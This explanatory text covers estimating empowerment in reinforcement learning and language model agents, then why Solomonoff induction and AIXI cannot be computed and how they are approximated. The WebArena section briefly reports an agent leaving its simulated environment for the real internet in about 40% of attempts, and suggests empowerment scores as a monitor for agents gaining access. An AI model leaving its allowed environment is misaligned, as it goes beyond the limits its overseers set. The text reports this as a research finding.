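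$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0) = I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0).$$

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker. A hiker maximising potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, because many trails start from it, while one maximising effective empowerment walks down a different trail for each code. An agent that has learned many skills from one starting point has therefore not learned to seek out good starting points. But its skills do give a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the state where they begin.

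The same paper proves a formula that could supply the missing upper bound:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $q$ is any reference distribution over future states, and $p$ ranges over the distributions that some policy can produce from $s_0$. One can therefore pick any $q$, find the policy whose future differs most from it, and use that difference as an upper bound on empowerment. In a small table, this bound is the highest single score in Blahut–Arimoto. In a large world, an incomplete search may miss the most distinctive policy and return a number too low to be an upper bound. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes is also an upper bound, but a crude one, because it is the same for a weak agent as for a strong one.

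### A classifier and two policies

*Scaling Empowered Agents*, from October 2026, turns skill learning into a method for seeking potential empowerment. It trains one policy to carry out skills and another to find states from which the skills work well. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The potential policy acts for 100 steps and arrives at some state $s_0$.
2. The program draws a random skill $z$, and the skill policy follows it for up to 300 further steps, or 900 in the game Crafter.
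3. A classifier learns to identify $z$ from $s_0$ and a later state.
4. The skill policy earns a reward of $\log\frac{q(z\mid s_0,s')}{p(z)}$ for each state $s'$ it reaches, where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill and $p$ is the probability of drawing that skill by chance.
5. The program estimates the average reward that eight random skills would earn from a given state. The potential policy earns this estimate as its own reward, so it learns to visit states with high values.

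With four equally likely skills, for example, a random guess is correct 25% of the time. If the classifier always assigns the correct skill a probability of 70%, the score is $\log_2(0.7/0.25) = 1.49$ bits, out of a maximum of two. If it assigns only 25%, the score is zero, because the later states carry no information about the skill.

This is the Barber–Agakov bound with skills in place of action sequences. The average score cannot exceed the effective empowerment of the skill policy, which cannot exceed the potential empowerment of the state. Ji and colleagues prove that the true effective empowerment never falls from one round to the next if the classifier fits perfectly and each policy update is exact. They note that neither condition holds for neural networks.

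They tested the method in a survival game and in simulations of robots:

| Test | Variables that count towards empowerment | New method | Earlier empowerment methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a game of gathering, building and fighting | The inventory (12 numbers) | Unlocked 7–8 of 22 achievements per game | Not run |
| Ant, a four-legged robot in an arena with a ball | All 42 variables | Walked to the central region and stayed there | Barely moved |
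| AntSoccer, the same robot and ball | The ball's position | Walked to the ball, then kicked it in different directions | Did not reach the ball consistently |
| BuilderBench, a gripper with three cubes | The positions of the cubes | Moved close to the cubes, then knocked them in different directions | Disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them |

The earlier methods were LatentGCE and one by Mohamed and Rezende. Ji and colleagues had to reconstruct much of both, so these comparisons are better evidence of how hard the methods are to scale than of how well they could perform at their best. The new method's results were consistent across five training runs.

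In Crafter, the agent is compared with published results for other exploration methods that use no external reward, the best of which unlocked about 5.5 achievements. The agent received no reward for achievements, yet it learned to make tools, fight zombies and build shelters out of plants and crafting tables. Seeking control over its inventory gave it a substantial hint, however, because most achievements in the game involve collecting, making or placing items. The researchers left health and hunger out of what the agent seeks to control because a skill that injures the agent is as easy to recognise as one that heals it, so the agent would learn both.

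### Where the method departs from its own theory

According to the definition, the classifier should learn from the state in which the skill actually began. In the continuous simulations this caused it to overfit to the starting states. Ji and colleagues therefore took both states from anywhere along a trajectory. Halfway through, however, the current state may already reveal the skill, since a robot five metres east of its starting point is probably following an "east" skill. The classifier then learns from

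$$I(Z;S,S_+) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;S_+\mid S),$$

and only the last term measures influence over the future.

This probably makes the bound looser but still valid. The inequality holds for any classifier whose probabilities add up to one, provided that the program scores it on fresh skills from the true starting state. Other shortcuts are more serious. A network predicts the average scores and can overestimate or underestimate them. In the robot simulations, the program also relabels old experience with whichever skill seems to fit it best, which the researchers acknowledge introduces bias. The reported values are therefore proxies based on a lower bound, and nobody has checked them against exact empowerment in these large worlds.

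For Crafter, the researchers followed the definition of empowerment. They copied the game at the point where a skill began and ran new skills from the copy. This requires a simulator, because a physical environment can't be copied.

In some experiments, the empowerment estimate and the agent's behaviour did not improve together. The reward includes a term that makes the classifier's probabilities add up to one, and the program phases it in during training. Leaving this term out in Crafter raised the agent's score to more than nine achievements, but the values no longer estimated a lower bound. Including it from the start led to far fewer achievements. In Ant, a more flexible classifier gave higher empowerment estimates but worse behaviour. In AntSoccer, the agent trained with that classifier covered only 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version.

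A theorem from Ji and colleagues in *The Geometry of Empowerment* helps explain this. Empowerment in a continuous world can grow without limit even when the skills' outcomes are almost identical and make almost no difference to any reward that varies smoothly with the outcome. To discourage such skills, *Scaling Empowered Agents* adds noise to the classifier's input in the continuous tests. It also evaluates the agents by distances and achievements, as well as by bits.

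### Estimates from recorded data

All these methods need an agent that can try things out. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates potential empowerment from old recordings alone. This is difficult because the recordings show what some unknown policy did, not what the best set of skills would have done.

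The method learns 50 imaginary skills. For each skill, a network predicts how likely the agent would be to end up in each future state. Training uses single recorded steps and requires the network's prediction for one state to agree with its prediction for the next. The method then adjusts the skill policy to make the 50 predicted futures easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying too far from the recorded actions. The final estimate is the mutual information between the skill and its predicted future. Because this estimate relies on predicted rather than real outcomes, it can be too high or too low.

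Garg and colleagues judge their empowerment estimates by whether the maps look right, rather than by comparison with known values, because they consider true empowerment intractable in their continuous test worlds. Estimated empowerment peaks at the junctions of a maze and around the ball in the soccer arena, and it drops sharply at a teleporter that sends the agent to a random exit. Four older estimators, adapted to recorded data, gave noisy or useless maps, and one of them returned its maximum possible value almost everywhere.

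These checks are sensible but weak, and the result can depend on a single setting. With one dataset, multiplying the penalty by ten changed estimated empowerment at the ball from a peak to a low point. The recordings near the ball showed mostly dribbling, so under the larger penalty the skills all became dribbling and could not be told apart. The estimates have some indirect support from their use as an exploration bonus, which improved learning over the basic method in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and did no harm in the others. However, the researchers tuned the size of the bonus for each combination.

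### Measuring language model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply the idea to language models that act through text, such as a model operating a web browser. Their method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment, which is how much information the agent's next action gives about a later state, given the current state. It does not search for the policy that would maximize this quantity.

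Text adds a difficulty because many different sentences can describe the same situation. EELMA converts each text into a short list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. It then trains two scoring functions to identify the true later observation among a set of alternatives. One function uses only the current observation, and the other also uses the action. The estimate of empowerment is the average difference between their scores.

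Each function trains on a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference. If the true quantities are 3.0 and 2.5 bits and the estimates are 2.9 and 2.0, the estimated difference is 0.9 bits instead of 0.5. EELMA is therefore a proxy, and it sometimes gives negative values, which true mutual information cannot have.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in a small grid world with boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with 81 configurations for four disks. They compared its estimates with ones made by counting how often each action led to each later state. The rank correlation between the two sets, where 1 means the same order, was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they paraphrased the descriptions in the grid world, the typical error was 0.30 bits for direct counting and 0.05 for EELMA. For the paraphrased Hanoi puzzle they report a typical error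 of 0.13 bits, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the average estimate is 0.025 bits and the true average is 0.295.

They also used Blahut–Arimoto to calculate the maximum empowerment any agent could have in these games. As the games became more complex, the language models achieved a smaller share of this maximum. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment in the grid world from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

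The link with success on realistic tasks is less consistent. Four models from 2024 and 2025 attempted tasks in four domains of WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Empowerment correlated strongly with reward in three domains (0.83 to 0.94), but not in online shopping, where reasoning about prices may be harder than reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of the simple measures of variety.

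The exceptions show that a model can raise its estimated empowerment without doing better at the task. On the discussion site, one model left the simulation for the real internet in about 40% of its attempts, which raised its estimate but didn't help with the task. In a customer-service test, larger models had higher estimates when they handled airline bookings, but smaller models had higher estimates in the retail version, where every model failed at least 93% of the time. The smaller models made up many invalid commands, and the varied error messages counted as influence.

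EELMA was better at picking out important moments. In one experiment, the agent had to find a password and log in to a site's administration page. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.09. A monitor could use this score to notice an agent gaining access, even if nobody had listed logging in as something to watch for.

Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to estimate empowerment from a definition and a summary of the observed transitions. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, but the true values were fractions of a bit. The model's answers were 10 to 25 times too high, mostly because of this difference in scale. The experiment does not show how well a model would estimate empowerment in bits.

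### How much can a sample certify?

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020), David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a limit that applies even to a perfect network. Suppose a procedure takes $N$ samples and outputs a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with high probability for any data distribution. Then, except with small probability, its output cannot exceed a small multiple of $\ln N$, however large the true value is.

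For example, suppose a log records 1,000 episodes. In each one, an agent sends a 100-bit command and a display shows exactly that command. All 1,000 commands are different. If the agent chooses evenly among all $2^{100}$ commands, the mutual information between command and display is 100 bits. But the same log could also come from an agent that chooses evenly among a fixed set of a million randomly picked commands, in which case the mutual information is only $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$ bits.

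A thousand draws from a million commands contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and a log without repeats looks the same in both cases. A procedure that is correct 99% of the time must therefore report at most 19.9 bits for nearly all such logs, even when the true value is 100 bits. In general, $N$ samples can certify only about $2\log_2 N$ bits, so certifying all 100 would take around $10^{15}$ samples.

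Estimators that identify the true option among several candidates have a similar upper limit, set by the number of candidates. One that compares the true action with seven others cannot exceed $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, as Garg and colleagues note of one of their baselines. The fully normalised reward in *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses 1,024 candidates, which limits it to 10 bits.

McAllester and Stratos's limit applies when nobody knows how often the agent uses each action. An experimenter who assigns the skills knows these frequencies and can certify much more mutual information. Suppose the experimenter draws 40-bit commands uniformly at random, and a decoder fixed in advance identifies the command correctly in all 1,000 new trials. The decoder's true error rate is then below 0.3% with 95% confidence. By Fano's inequality, an error rate that low means the mutual information is at least 39.8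 bits, about twice what anyone could certify from a passive log of the same length.

A claim of high empowerment therefore needs either a very large log or an experiment with assigned skills and separate test trials. Song and colleagues report only values below one bit for language models, so the limit does not affect their results, and bias in the estimator is the greater concern. If an agent has much more influence, a log of its ordinary behaviour may be enough to certify only a small part of its empowerment, so a low certified value is not evidence that its true empowerment is low.

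## Why can no program carry out Solomonoff induction or run AIXI?

For any program that predicts sequences, one can write a second program whose output the first always predicts badly. Solomonoff induction eventually predicts the output of every such second program well, so no program can carry it out. AIXI relies on the same kind of prediction and is uncomputable for the same reason. Its need to choose the best action raises two further difficulties.

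### Mixing hypotheses

Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and gives a probability for each possible next digit. A hypothesis $\mu_i$ assigns a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite string $x$. A Bayesian mixture gives each hypothesis a positive weight $w(i)$, with a total of at most one, and adds up the weighted probabilities:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x).$$

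The mixture's probability that digit $b$ follows $x$ is $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$, so hypotheses that gave high probabilities to the digits so far get more weight in the next prediction.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) compares predictors by logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability $p$ to the digit that came up loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is one bit for a probability of 50%, two bits for 25% and nothing for 100%. The losses over a whole string add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability the predictor gave the string. Regret is the predictor's total loss minus a competitor's total loss on the same string.

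The mixture's regret against hypothesis $i$ is never more than $-\log_2 w(i)$, whatever the string. The sum $\xi(x)$ includes the term $w(i)\mu_i(x)$, and no other term is negative, so $\xi(x) \geq w(i)\mu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\leq\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) - \log_2 w(i).$$

For example, suppose the mixture contains a fair coin with weight 3/4 and a source that always produces 1 with weight 1/4. At first the mixture gives the digit 1 a probability of 62.5%. After ten 1s in a row, it has lost 1.996 bits in total and gives an eleventh 1 a probability of 99.9%. Its total loss will never exceed $-\log_2\frac{1}{4} = 2$ bits, however long the run continues. If a 0 appears, the weight of the "always 1" hypothesis falls to zero, and the mixture's regret against the fair coin is 0.415 bits from then on.

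The bound applies most widely when the mixture includes every hypothesis that a program can calculate. Such a mixture exists, because one can number all programs and give each a smaller weight than the last. Against a hypothesis with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the mixture's regret is at most 1,000 bits, which over a billion digits averages at most a millionth of a bit per digit.

The bound holds even if no hypothesis is true, though in that case they may all predict badly. If the data come from a computable source, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) restates a theorem Solomonoff proved in 1978, that if the shortest program for the source is $K$ bits long, the squared errors of Solomonoff induction over an endless sequence add up to at most about $0.35K$ on average.

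### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method of induction. Putnam required such a method to detect, eventually, every pattern that a program can produce. He also required the method itself to be computable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method meets both conditions. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence as follows:

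1. Calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next digit.
2. Add a digit to which it gave a probability of at most one half.
3. Repeat with the longer sequence.

The two probabilities add up to one, so at least one digit always has a probability of at most one half. The sequence always continues with such a digit, so the predictor loses at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable because the predictor is, so the program that generates it could predict it with no loss. After a million digits, the predictor's regret is at least a million bits.

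A program that calculates probabilities to finite precision may be unable to determine whether a probability is exactly one half. It can still find a digit with a probability below 0.51, and if that digit comes next, the predictor's log loss is at least 0.97 bits.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After $k$ ones in $n$ digits, it gives the next 1 a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If the construction chooses 0 whenever both digits are equally likely, it produces 0101010101, repeating forever. After 100 digits, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 103 bits on this simple pattern. Mixing in a hypothesis that predicts alternation would improve the predictor, but it would still be computable, so it would fail on some other sequence.

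The mixture of all computable hypotheses has no such sequence, because its regret against each hypothesis is bounded. The mixture is therefore not computable. To calculate it, a program would need a list of the hypotheses that give an answer for every string, but the halting problem makes it impossible to identify all the programs that get stuck on some string and must be left out.

Putnam's two conditions also conflict when the hypotheses are sentences in a logical language instead of programs. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study ways of assigning probabilities to sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth must have probability one, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.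 Basing the probabilities on what is provable instead of what is true makes them definable, but still not computable.

### Keeping the programs that get stuck

Solomonoff's 1964 paper contained several proposals, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin later made one of them rigorous. That proposal does not require finding the programs that get stuck, because it keeps them in the mixture.

Imagine a universal machine that reads coin tosses as its program and prints digits as it goes, without ever erasing one. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with $x$:

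$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum counts each program only up to the point where it has printed $x$. A ten-bit program contributes $1/1024$, the chance that ten coin tosses produce its bits.

Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more. Suppose the programs that print $x$ have a total weight of 0.010. Programs that continue with 0 account for 0.006 of this, programs that continue with 1 for 0.003, and programs that print nothing more for 0.001. The prediction is 60% for 0 and 30% for 1, with 10% missing. A function that can lose probability this way is called a semimeasure, and its defining condition is $M(x0)+M(x1)\leq M(x)$. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg regards it mainly as a technical device, because digits in the sequence could also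 represent the end of the world.

This device makes the list of hypotheses computable, since a program can list every machine without checking which ones get stuck. $M$ is equivalent to a weighted mixture of all the semimeasures that these machines define, and is itself one of them. Putnam's construction doesn't work against $M$ directly, because it requires determining which digit is less likely under $M$. Running programs for a while gives only a lower bound on each digit's weight, and programs that have not yet printed anything could reverse which digit is less likely.

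The regret bound also holds for $M$. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) explain in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that if a 200-bit prefix makes the universal machine imitate another machine, $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-200}$ times the probability the other machine gives $x$. $M$'s regret against that machine is therefore at most 200 bits.

The weights come from treating 0 and 1 as equally likely at each bit of the program, so they depend on the code. If the first bit separates vegetables from fruit and a second bit separates apples from oranges, a carrot has probability 1/2, and an apple and an orange each have probability 1/4. If each item has its own letter instead, all three have probability 1/3.

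### Why the predictions are harder than the prior

A program can approach $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that prints $x$. But a prediction is a ratio of two such sums, so its estimate can rise or fall as more programs are counted. Suppose that after a million steps the programs known to print $x$ have a total weight of $10/1024$, and those known to continue with 1 have $6/1024$. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 60%. If a nine-bit program is then found to print $x$ and then 0, the estimate falls to $6/12$, or 50%. If an eight-bit program later prints $x$ and then 1, it rises to $10/16$, or 62.5%.

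A cleverer method could not fix this by giving estimates of the predictions that only rise. Leike and Hutter first proved this in 2015, and Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof. Suppose such a method existed:

1. Extend the sequence with 1s until the method guarantees that the next digit is 1 with a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because a program could produce an endless run of 1s and Solomonoff induction would learn the pattern.
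2. Add a 0 instead, then return to the first step.

The resulting sequence is computable, so Solomonoff induction's predictions should converge to the correct digits. Yet each time a 0 appears, Solomonoff induction has given 1 a probability above one half. The supposed method for computing the predictions therefore cannot exist, and the predictions are only limit computable.

Admitting every limit-computable predictor to the mixture would still not produce a class of predictors with a universal member. Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's construction works again if we imagine a machine that can also look up the answer to any halting problem, so the best predictor for the larger class lies outside it. The same happens at every higher level of the hierarchy.

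Leike and Hutter classify four versions of Solomonoff's prior, none of which is computable:

| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of the next digit |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| $M$, rescaled so that the next-digit probabilities add up to one | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Only programs with endless output | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
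| Only programs with endless output, rescaled | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |

Rescaling $M$ restores ordinary probabilities, and the regret bound still holds because rescaling never lowers the probability of a string. Removing the programs that stop printing is much harder, because it requires knowing which programs print forever.

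### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI applies a similar mixture to an agent whose actions affect what it observes. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $\nu$ is now a possible environment, and gives the probability of each series of percepts for any series of actions. AIXI weights environments by simplicity, in proportion to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. The mixture is

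$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}).$$

Given the history $h$ of earlier actions and percepts, AIXI in its original form chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\;\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(\gamma_t r_t+\dots+\gamma_m r_m\big)\,\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h,a_{t:m}).$$

The discounts $\gamma_t, \gamma_{t+1}, \dots$ make distant rewards count for less. The formula takes the best action at each future step and averages over what the agent might observe next, out to a horizon $m$ that grows without limit.

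Suppose, for example, that one lever always gives a reward of 0.6. A second lever always gives 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and the two worlds have equal weight. If the agent has one pull left, the first lever is better, because the second gives only 0.5 on average. With two pulls and no discounting, it is better to try the second lever first. In the first world the agent gets 1 twice, and in the second it switches levers and gets 0.6 in total. The average is 1.3, compared with 1.2 from pulling the first lever twice. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for when to explore, as *From AGI to ASI* points out.

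AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. To prove this, Leike and Hutter assume that a program could calculate AIXI's actions and construct an environment that runs that program. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. Once the agent first acts differently, the environment gives the full reward of 1 at every step.

This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some positive weight, say one in a million. As AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, its expected reward falls towards zero. But the environment has correctly predicted every percept, so its weight never drops below one in a million, and the expected reward for departing from AIXI's policy is always at least a millionth of the maximum. Eventually this exceeds the expected reward for following the policy, so the policy is not the best one, which contradicts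 the definition of AIXI.

### Worlds that end, and ties between actions

The original formula also has a flaw that makes AIXI harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictions. The mixture keeps programs that get stuck, so it includes worlds that end. The formula multiplies the total reward up to the horizon $m$ by the probability of receiving percepts all the way to $m$. If a world ends earlier, this probability is zero, and the rewards received before the end are not counted.

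Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an agent in a known world that has two actions. One earns a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The other earns a tiny reward, after which the world continues forever but gives no more reward. An agent following the formula chooses the tiny reward.

Applying the original definition requires knowing which worlds last for ever, and no amount of simulation can confirm that. As a result, AIXI is not limit computable on some universal machines, even if the agent is allowed to fall slightly short of the best value.

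Leike and Hutter's correction multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching the step at which the agent receives it. Because no reward is negative, looking further ahead then never lowers the expected reward. With this change, the value of each action is limit computable.

Ties remain a problem because a program can only estimate the value of each action. If two actions have exactly the same value, either is a correct choice, but the first may have the higher estimate after one hour and the second after two. A program that always chooses the action with the higher estimate may therefore never settle on one. A rule such as "choose the first action in a tie" does not help, because the program cannot determine whether the values are exactly equal or differ by an amount too small to detect yet.

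The solution is to accept an agent whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best. The program can then keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by a fixed margin. Since the estimates settle, it changes its choice only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter prove that such an agent is limit computable for any $\varepsilon > 0$. They also allow $\varepsilon$ to shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent's shortfall can tend to zero.

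| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
| AIXI, corrected definition | Not computable; at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

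Leike and Hutter state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable. For the corrected definition, however, their proofs that ties can prevent limit computability cover only a related agent in one specially built environment. Leike and Hutter leave open whether the exactly optimal version of corrected AIXI is limit computable.

Even the best-behaved version of AIXI may also be a poor ideal because it can explore too little to overcome misleading initial weights. Leike and Hutter therefore construct a limit-computable agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough. If the discounts meet certain conditions, the average gap between this agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment.

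### Planning when part of the world is hidden

An agent that knows the rules of its environment still has to plan, and planning alone can be uncomputable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999 for problems with a finite number of states, some of them hidden from the agent, and no limit on the number of steps. If the agent sees nothing, it can only choose a list of actions in advance. No program can decide, for every such problem, whether any list, however long, reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Trying longer and longer lists will find one if it exists, but the search never ends if none exists.

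Discounting makes a near-best plan computable because a program can ignore the distant future with a known error, as it can for empowerment. This is why the table's only computable entry is in the first row. Even an agent within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's optimum is uncomputable because the environment is unknown, so the agent has to weigh every program that might be generating its percepts.

### Agents that predict each other

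AIXI is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't properly cover a world that contains another agent like it. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. They look for a set of strategies that includes each player's best response to uncertainty over that same set. The difficulty resembles Putnam's, because a player who can predict an opponent can also do the opposite of what the opponent expects.

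*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the device. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the two outputs are equally likely. If it returns yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which makes the outputs equally likely and the random answer consistent.

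Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to uncertainty about which strategies in the set opponents use. They show that these strategies are limit computable. Handling opponents of equal ability therefore requires no higher level of computability than the near-optimal version of AIXI does.

### What happens when the user stops

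Solomonoff's predictions and the near-optimal version of AIXI both meet Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal agent be at least limit computable. Sterkenburg doubts that this makes them achievable in practice. A forecaster predicting tomorrow's weather cannot wait for the estimates to settle and must stop the calculation at some point.

If a program can carry out the rule for when to stop, the calculation and the rule together form a computable predictor. For example, the rule might be to run every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^n$ steps before predicting digit $n$. Putnam's construction then produces a computable sequence on which this predictor loses at least one bit per digit. If no program can carry out the rule, the user cannot follow it. Either way, Sterkenburg argues, nobody can use a method that is reliable on every computable sequence.

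The argument is sound, and more computing power does not overcome it. How much it matters depends on the data. Most natural data are presumably not built to defeat a particular forecaster, but an opponent with enough computing power could construct such data by running the forecaster's program at every step, as Putnam's construction does. A sequence that defeats a predictor can also have a much simpler source and may occur without any opponent, like the alternating digits that defeat Laplace's rule.

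A program that stops can still keep the regret bound if it mixes a limited list of hypotheses whose probabilities it can calculate in full. Its regret against each hypothesis $i$ on the list is at most $-\log_2 w(i)$, but it has no guarantee against hypotheses outside the list.

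## What survives when Solomonoff induction and AIXI are approximated?

Computable approximations keep some of the original guarantees, but only relative to a limited set of hypotheses or only on average. How much survives depends on the method of approximation. One can limit the length and running time of programs, give slow programs less weight, compute the mixture exactly over a simpler class of hypotheses, or train a neural network to imitate the mixture.

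### Limits on length and running time

Hutter proposed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, together with the original. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and a figure for the reward it expects to earn. A bad program could output a huge figure, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overestimate:

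1. Before acting, search all proofs up to a fixed length, and keep every program of at most $l$ bits that some proof shows never to overestimate its expected reward.
2. At each time step, run all these programs for up to $t$ steps.
3. Take the action of the program with the highest figure.

AIXItl can then guarantee an expected reward at least as high as any of these programs could. But AIXItl excludes a good program if it can't be verified with a short proof.

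The computation for each action grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, so every extra bit of program length $l$ doubles the time. Suppose $l$ is 100 bits, about the length of 12 typed characters, and $t$ is a million steps. One action then takes $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ steps, or about 40 billion years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, from 2002, has no sharp cutoff and instead gives slow programs less weight. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Hutter analysed a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016):

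$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps program $p$ takes to print $x$. Taking 1,024 steps instead of one reduces a program's weight as much as adding ten bits to its length.

The time penalty makes the prior computable. Before the penalty is applied, the programs' weights add up to at most one, so all programs that need more than $T$ steps contribute at most $1/T$ in total. Running every program for $T$ steps therefore gives $S(x)$ to within $1/T$. But $S(x)$ can be as small as roughly $2^{-n}$ for a string of $n$ digits, so $T$ has to exceed $2^n$ to keep the error smaller than $S(x)$. A program can read up to $T$ bits in that time, so there are up to $2^T$ programs to try.

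Filan and colleagues give a doubly exponential upper limit on the time needed to compute the variant and prove that no polynomial-time method exists. But the variant learns to predict any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. They prove this for Schmidhuber's original version only when the sequence contains no randomness. Neither result covers data from a short program that runs very slowly.

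### A class small enough to mix exactly

Context tree weighting (CTW), which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, uses trees instead of general programs as its hypotheses. Each tree predicts the next digit from the last few. One tree might use only the last digit, while another uses the last three digits if the most recent is a 0 and only the last digit if it is a 1. With a memory of at most five digits, there are 458,330 such trees.

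CTW mixes all of them without listing them. For each context $c$, meaning a particular run of recent digits, it counts the zeros and ones that have followed. It then gives equal weight to predicting from these counts and to looking one digit further back:

$$P_w(c)=\tfrac{1}{2}P_{\mathrm{KT}}(c)+\tfrac{1}{2}P_w(0c)\,P_w(1c).$$

$P_{\mathrm{KT}}(c)$ is the probability that the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule gives to the digits seen after $c$. After $k$ ones in $n$ digits, the rule gives a probability of $(k+\frac12)/(n+1)$ that the next digit is 1. A new digit affects only the contexts that match the latest digits, so with a memory of five, CTW updates six contexts instead of 458,330 trees.

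The regret bound still holds in full for these trees. For example, a tree that always uses the last two digits has four contexts. On any sequence of a million digits, CTW's regret against this tree is at most 47 bits, about 7 for identifying the tree and 40 for learning its four probabilities.

CTW has no such bound against other programs. Suppose a sequence has a 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else. A very short program can print it, but the gaps between the 1s eventually exceed any fixed memory, so CTW never learns to predict the 1s.

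In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that replaces AIXI's mixture of programs with context tree weighting (CTW). The agent isn't given the rules of the games it plays, so it uses CTW to learn to predict observations and rewards from recent history, including its own actions. It plans by sampling possible futures from this model rather than searching all of them, and spends more samples on actions that look promising. With enough samples, it finds the best action according to the model, up to a fixed horizon.

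| Task | Difficulty | Best possible average reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | A tiger waits behind one of two doors, and listening gives the right door 85% of the time | 1.08 per step | Close to the best |
| 4×4 grid | The agent has to find a corner, but its sensor always shows the same thing | 0.24 per step | Close to the best |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | The opponent repeats rock after winning with it | 0.25 per round | Close to the best |
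| Kuhn poker, with three cards | The opponent plays an optimal strategy | 0.056 per hand | Close to the best |
| Pacman | The agent sees only nearby walls and whatever is in its line of sight | Unknown | Improved, but did not master the game |

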